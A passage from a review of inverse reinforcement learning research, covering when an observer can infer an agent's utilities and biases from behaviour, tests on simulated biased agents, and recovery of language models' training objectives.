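Once the observer has limited the possible planners, seeing the agent act in different situations can help separate those that remain. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows that decisions under uncertainty are especially informative. In one example, an emergency room doctor must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who isn't having one, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat someone who is. The best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c.

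If tests were always conclusive, good doctors would all treat the same patients whatever their value of c, and no amount of data would reveal it. When cases are uncertain, c is the probability at which the doctor starts to treat. Laidlaw and Russell prove that an observer can find it to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, from

m ≥ log(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

decisions, where p_c measures how common borderline cases are. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p_c is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

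The method also works for some biased doctors. Suppose a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows this, essentially the same formula applies. If the observer doesn't know which information the doctor ignores, they can still find c under further technical conditions, but the number of decisions needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. If the observer knows only that the doctor's decisions are close to optimal, they may not be able to find c even with unlimited data.

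Laidlaw and Russell separate a preference from a systematic bias, but they need normative assumptions to do it. They assume that the observer knows the true probabilities and that the doctor minimises expected cost given the information used. They also assume that a correct decision is always better than an incorrect one, which excludes a doctor who wants to harm patients and consistently fails.

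Research on perception has produced a similar result. When people estimate the tilt of a bar, their answers depend on their prior belief about which angles are likely and on a loss function, which sets how much errors of each size matter. Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, warned that different combinations of such components can produce indistinguishable answers. Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, worked out when this happens.

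If the visual noise is small and the same on every trial, a change in the prior can exactly offset a change in the loss function. If an experimenter assumes that the loss is the sixth power of the error when it is really the square, the model will fit just as well, but an angle that the visual system encodes with twice the precision will seem twice as expected as it really is, relative to the others. More trials of the same kind won't reveal the mistake, but varying the noise, for example by showing the bar for less time, usually will, because the two explanations predict different changes in people's errors. Hahn and colleagues assume throughout that people are Bayesian and that their loss is some power of the error, so their proof is about identifying the correct model within that family.

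### How accurate the assumptions have to be

No model of human planning will be exactly right, so it matters how much error the inference can tolerate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) answers this for the standard models. An observer who assumes perfectly optimal choice has no guarantee if the agent departs from it in any way. If the observer assumes softmax choice and only needs to learn which policy would be best for the agent, the inference works for any agent that sometimes takes every action but takes the best one more often than any other, whatever the pattern of its errors. This guarantee doesn't cover an agent whose most common action is a mistake, like the man who usually ends up in the café. If the observer wants to rank all policies correctly, the softmax model can safely be wrong only about β in the agent's choice rule.

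The observer also has to know how the agent discounts the future. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a tiny error in an exponential discount rate can lead to a very large error in the inferred utilities.

Suppose an observer thinks that an agent discounts utility by a factor of 0.91 per step of delay, when the true factor is 0.90. The observer considers a utility function that adds 9,100 for entering a certain room and subtracts 10,000 for leaving it one step later. At 0.91 the two amounts cancel, so the observer expects them to have no effect on behaviour and can't rule them out. At 0.90 the later loss is discounted to 9,000, so the inferred utility function gives each visit a net value of 100, even though the agent may not care about the room at all. Scaling up both amounts increases the error.

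This is a worst case, and a prior that excludes such utility functions would reduce the danger. Evans and colleagues restrict utilities to bounded ranges, which has some of this effect. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the utilities could avoid some of their negative results, if the true utilities satisfy the restriction. They leave open whether an equivalent theorem holds for hyperbolic discounting.

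If an agent discounts hyperbolically, knowing its true utilities isn't enough to determine which policy is best for it. In an example from Skalse and Abate's paper on non-exponential discounting, a Naive agent pays to join a gym, intending to exercise, but then prefers to go home once it has joined. An observer who recovered its utilities perfectly would still have to decide whether exercising or going home is the best policy for this agent.

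## Tests on agents whose goals and biases are known

Parameter recovery tests an inference method on simulated agents. A researcher chooses an agent's utilities and biases, simulates its behaviour, gives the method only that behaviour, and checks whether the method recovers the chosen utilities and biases. This measures the method's accuracy, which the maze and restaurant experiments couldn't measure because they compared models only with human judgments.

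Success in such a test is weaker evidence about a method than failure. Simulated agents usually choose in exactly the way the method allows for, so a method could recover every simulated Naive agent's utilities and still infer the wrong utilities for a real smoker who doesn't discount hyperbolically. But a method that fails even under these conditions is unlikely to work on real people.

A method can't separate an agent's utilities from its planner using behaviour alone, so each test also has to supply extra information. The studies below differ in what they supply and what the method must infer.

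### Learning the planner from data

Evans and his colleagues wrote hyperbolic discounting into the planner by hand. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner instead. Their planner is a neural network that takes a map and a set of utilities and returns the probability of each action. They can fit its output to the agent's actions by adjusting the network, or by holding the network fixed and adjusting the utilities.

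The two methods tested both assume that the agent plans in the same way in similar environments. The first is given the agent's utilities in some tasks, learns the planner from those tasks, and uses it to infer the utilities in the others. The second is given no utilities but assumes that the agent is close to optimal. It trains a network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the network and the utilities together to fit the biased agent's behavior.

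The test environments were random 14×14 grids with seven squares that had positive or negative utility. There were six kinds of agent:

- an unbiased agent
- a Naive and a Sophisticated hyperbolic discounter
- a myopic agent that plans only a few steps ahead
- an overconfident agent that underestimates the chance of slipping off course
- an underconfident agent that overestimates it

Each kind of agent had a noiseless version, which always took the action it ranked highest, and a noisy version, which chose actions by softmax. The methods received 8,000 demonstrations from an agent, each consisting of the agent's policy in one grid. The first method learned the planner from 7,000 of these and inferred the utilities in the remaining 1,000.

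Shah and colleagues scored each method by giving its inferred utilities to a perfect planner and measuring how much of the attainable true utility the planner collected. The first column below comes from their paper, and the other two are averages of their results over the six noiseless agents and the six noisy agents, respectively.

| Planner the observer uses | All agents | Noiseless | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
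| Network trained on optimal agents | 67.0% | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained on softmax agents | 79.7% | 75% | 85% |
| Learned from tasks with known utilities | 89.5% | 87% | 92% |
| Learned from a near-optimal start | 86.4% | 87% | 86% |
| Learned without that start | 2.6% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact optimal planner, no network | 71.9% | 96% | 48% |

Learning the planner beats both fixed assumptions on average, mostly because each assumption is wrong about the noise for half of the agents. An observer who knew whether the agent was noisy and picked the matching assumption would average about 86%, the same as the second method and four points below the first. Almost all of that four-point gain from learning the bias comes from the noisy hyperbolic discounters (Naive and Sophisticated). The first method scores about 99% on these agents, compared with 77% and 75% under the softmax assumption.

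The exact planner in the last row assumes an optimal agent, yet it scores 96% on noiseless Naive agents. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because the score depends mainly on finding the best square. If the agent eventually gets there, even after detours, the observer can infer which square it is, and a perfect planner can then go there and stay. A score of 96% therefore doesn't mean that the observer recovered the utilities of the other squares.

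On noisy Naive agents, the same planner scores 48%. An observer who doesn't allow for random steps has to explain them by assigning utility to squares the agent reached by accident. The noise seems to matter more than the discounting here, because the exact planner scores 9% on noisy agents with no bias.

On noiseless unbiased agents, using the network also lowers the score, from 98.1% with the exact planner to 86.9% and 88.5% with the two learning methods. (The main text gives 86.2% for the second method, but the appendix shows that this figure belongs to a variant that adjusts the network and the utilities in turn.) Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using a network is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. This is true for the noiseless agents, but the learned planners did far better than the exact one on the noisy agents.

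The 2.6% in the fifth row is the score without the assumption that the agent is close to optimal. It was the same for all twelve agents, as would be expected if the network had learned to copy the behaviour and ignore the utilities. The impossibility theorem relies on this kind of planner to fit any behaviour.

This planner was nevertheless the best at predicting what agents would do. Shah and colleagues moved the walls, kept the utilities the same, and checked how often each method predicted the agent's next action. For noiseless Naive agents, the network without the near-optimal start was right 71% of the time, the network with it 62%, and the exact planner, which had inferred the most useful utilities, only 25%. Several actions are often equally good, which lowers all three figures, but choosing a method by its predictions would still have meant choosing the one with nearly worthless utilities,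 a problem Christiano had warned of in 2015.

### Agents that plan only part of the way

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, attributed the agent's errors to its planning instead of its actions. Their agent searches a limited number of future states, 38 on average, and favours those that seem easy to reach and close to the goal. It carries out the partial plan it finds, then searches again.

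In mazes with locked doors, the agent judges closeness by grid distance and ignores the doors, which can produce systematic mistakes. In one example, it uses its only key on a door near the blue gem it wants, when it should first have collected two more keys, and can then never reach the gem.

The observer is given the agent's planning method and a list of possible goals, so it has to infer only the goal. For each possible goal, it keeps ten hypothetical plans, extends them as the agent moves, and gives more weight to those that match the observed steps.

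Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested this in four settings: a taxi carrying a passenger, a maze with doors, keys and gems, lettered blocks that spell words, and attacks on computer servers. The table covers only the paths they generated with the partial planner. It shows how often each observer ranked the true goal first after seeing three quarters of the path.

| Setting | Possible goals | Partial-planning observer | Softmax observer | Long-plan observer |
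|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Block words | 5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Server attacks | 20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The long-plan observer assumes that a plan's probability falls exponentially with how much longer it is than the shortest plan. The researchers let the softmax observer concentrate its calculations on the states that the test paths would visit. Without this advantage, it did no better than chance in the maze and server settings.

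Surprisingly, the observer with the correct model of the agent was usually the least accurate. If it could do the Bayesian calculation exactly, it should be at least as accurate on average as an observer with the wrong model. It probably did worse because ten plans per goal give only a rough approximation. It is faster, however, since the long-plan observer needs up to 30 times as much computation.

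The correct model does matter when a plan fails irreversibly. Once the agent has wasted its key, the long-plan observer finds no route to any gem and gives all three equal probability. The softmax observer favors the red gem, which would have taken the fewest steps to reach. Only the partial-planning observer infers that the agent wanted the blue one. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues show only two such failures in detail, and most of their settings don't allow irreversible failure, so the table hardly tests whether observers can infer goals from these failures.

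They also asked a handful of people to judge the agent's goal on ten maze paths. The partial-planning observer's probabilities had a correlation of 0.89 with people's answers, against 0.51 for the softmax observer. But in the table, the softmax observer is slightly more accurate at finding the true goal in the same kind of maze. Although the two comparisons used different settings, they show that an observer's judgments can be much closer to people's without being more accurate.

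In one test, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues told five volunteers which gem to get in a maze or which word to spell with blocks, then recorded what they did. The partial-planning observer ranked the assigned goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% with the blocks. These results are encouraging because nobody knew how the volunteers planned, but an assigned goal in a puzzle is much simpler than the preferences people have in everyday life.

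Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the method as relatively robust to wrong assumptions about the planner, but their supplement includes a case where it was less robust. When block-stacking agents used a good rule for judging their distance from the goal, the observer was right 77% of the time if it assumed the same rule, but only 33% of the time if it assumed that agents merely count unfinished parts of the goal.

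### Recovering what a driver ignores

In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) inferred biases instead of goals. Their observer is given the driver's utilities and has to infer biases in the driver's attention.

The simulated driver doesn't plan with the whole scene. It first picks a simplified picture C that contains only some of the objects, then plans optimally as if nothing else were there. It picks each picture with probability

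P(C) ∝ exp(V(C) − |C| + λ_ice n_ice + λ_cone n_cone + λ_parked n_parked)

V(C) is the utility the driver would actually get by planning with that picture, and |C| is the number of objects in it, which matters because each object takes effort to keep in mind. Each n counts the objects of one kind in the picture, and each λ is a bias towards noticing that kind, or towards ignoring it if λ is negative. The observer adds up the probability of the observed driving over all possible pictures and finds the λ values that maximize this total.

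On the driving grid, reaching the goal earns a reward of 100. Hitting a parked car carries a penalty of 100 and ends the trip, while hitting a cone carries a penalty of 10. Ice has no direct penalty, but the car may slip sideways into something else. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with biases between −50 and 50, and gave the observer 125 trips by each driver, spread over 25 scenes. The observer recovered the biases about ice and cones well, but was less accurate about parked cars.

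The bias for parked cars is harder to infer because ignoring one loses the driver so much reward. Suppose that a driver will certainly crash if it ignores a parked car. Compared with a driver that notices the car, it loses 100 for the crash and another 100 for missing the goal. A bias of −50 is far too weak to outweigh that loss of 200, so the driver notices the car whatever its bias, and the observer can't learn λ_parked from its driving. A driver that ignores a cone and hits it loses only 10. Noticing the cone takes effort worth 1, so a bias below −9 makes the driver more likely than not to ignore it. The observer can therefore learn about the bias by seeing whether the driver hits the cone.

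More trips through the same scenes would do little to reveal a bias that never changes the driving in those scenes. The observer would need scenes where overlooking a parked car has milder consequences, such as a short detour.

Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether standard inverse reinforcement learning could explain a driver with a moderate tendency to ignore ice. They gave it the true utilities and let it adjust the noise, the discount rate, and two added bonuses, one for driving on ice and one for driving on ice between cones. The original driver crossed each of two ice patches between cones about equally often. The driver from the best-fitting model crossed the first but largely avoided the second, drove more erratically, and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

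The standard method assumes that the driver knows about the ice and the risk of slipping, so it can explain driving on ice only as a liking for ice or as a random error. Neither produces the steady driving of someone who hasn't noticed the ice. The researchers chose this scene to show that the method can fail, so the result isn't evidence of how often it fails. A more flexible utility function, with a separate bonus for each patch, might also have fitted this scene better.

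The second test used ten traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded real-world driving. The biases concerned how other vehicles moved, such as whether they were on a collision course with the driver. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 215 drivers and gave the observer 80 trajectories from each, or about 12 minutes of driving. The observer recovered all three biases reliably, and more data barely reduced its error.

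The surrounding cars followed routes that people had driven, but the observer inferred the biases of simulated drivers only. It also assumed the same model of attention that had generated their driving. The result shows that the calculation works in realistic traffic, but it doesn't show that human drivers choose what to notice in this way. Banerjee and colleagues call testing on human behaviour an important next step.

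### Choosing a task that reveals the bias

When a scene hides a bias, a researcher can look for others that expose it. In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) looked for scenes that expose two limits on planning: how many steps ahead an agent looks, and how many observations it can remember. The observer knows the agent's utilities and has to infer both limits.

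The task is a tree of branching paths with a hidden payoff of −4, −2, 2 or 4 at each point after the start. Before choosing a path, the agent can reveal as many payoffs as it likes, paying 1 for each. The six types of simulated agent looked one, two or three steps ahead and remembered either the last two or the last five payoffs they had seen. For each tree, Dubey and colleagues calculated how far the observer's beliefs would move, on average, from the prior.

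| Depth of tree | Average information gained | Correct type ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 17% |
| 3 | 0.974 | 65% |
| 4 | 1.316 | 80% |
| 5 | 1.401 | 88% |

These figures come from 120 simulated datasets per tree. In the shallowest tree, the observer can only guess among the six types, presumably because there is too little to plan for or to forget. Deeper trees make the types behave differently, but they also require more clicks from the agent.

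Dubey and colleagues argue that no single tree is best for every purpose. In one of their examples, the shallowest tree identifies with perfect accuracy the agents who look one step ahead and remember two payoffs. But that tree gives the observer no information about an agent's type, and the observer is right exactly one time in six overall. The more likely explanation for the perfect score is that the observer breaks the six-way tie by always choosing this type.

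The calculation is slow, so they also trained a neural network to approximate it. The network ranked the trees correctly, but so did the simple rule of choosing the largest tree. In the deepest tree, the network named the right type only 46% of the time, compared with 88% for the exact calculation. As with Shah's learned planners, the approximation lost much of the information in the behaviour.

### Recovering a language model's objective

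Researchers have recently applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models, where they can compare the inferred goal with the one the model was trained on. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier's score as the utility. They then inferred a utility function for each model from examples of text and tested it on 500 sentences already labelled for toxicity. The function for the smaller model classified 84% correctly, and the one for the larger model 89%. This is a fairly easy test, because the researchers had already sorted the examples into toxic and non-toxic, so the method didn't have to discover that toxicity mattered. They also found several utility functions that classified the sentences about equally well but gave them quite different scores.

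Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, gave their method only outputs from the trained model and the original, labeled by source. The known goal was again defined by a toxicity classifier, and in a second experiment by a model that scores helpfulness. The inferred utility function scored the trained model's output higher in 75% to 77% of pairs for toxicity and about 73% for helpfulness. Updating in five rounds instead of one greatly reduced the uncertainty in the inferred utilities, but accuracy on pairs stayed about the same (75.2% against 76.0%).

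In a second check, Bou and colleagues used the inferred utilities to retrain the original model. After one round of updating, the utilities produced a model that avoided toxic words by writing meaningless fragments. After later rounds, the utilities reduced toxicity about as much as the real classifier had, and the text stayed fluent. The recovered objective could therefore reproduce the effect of the original training. But Bou and colleagues assume that the trained model's outputs differ from its objective only by random noise, so their test doesn't show whether the method could recover the objective of a model with a systematic bias.
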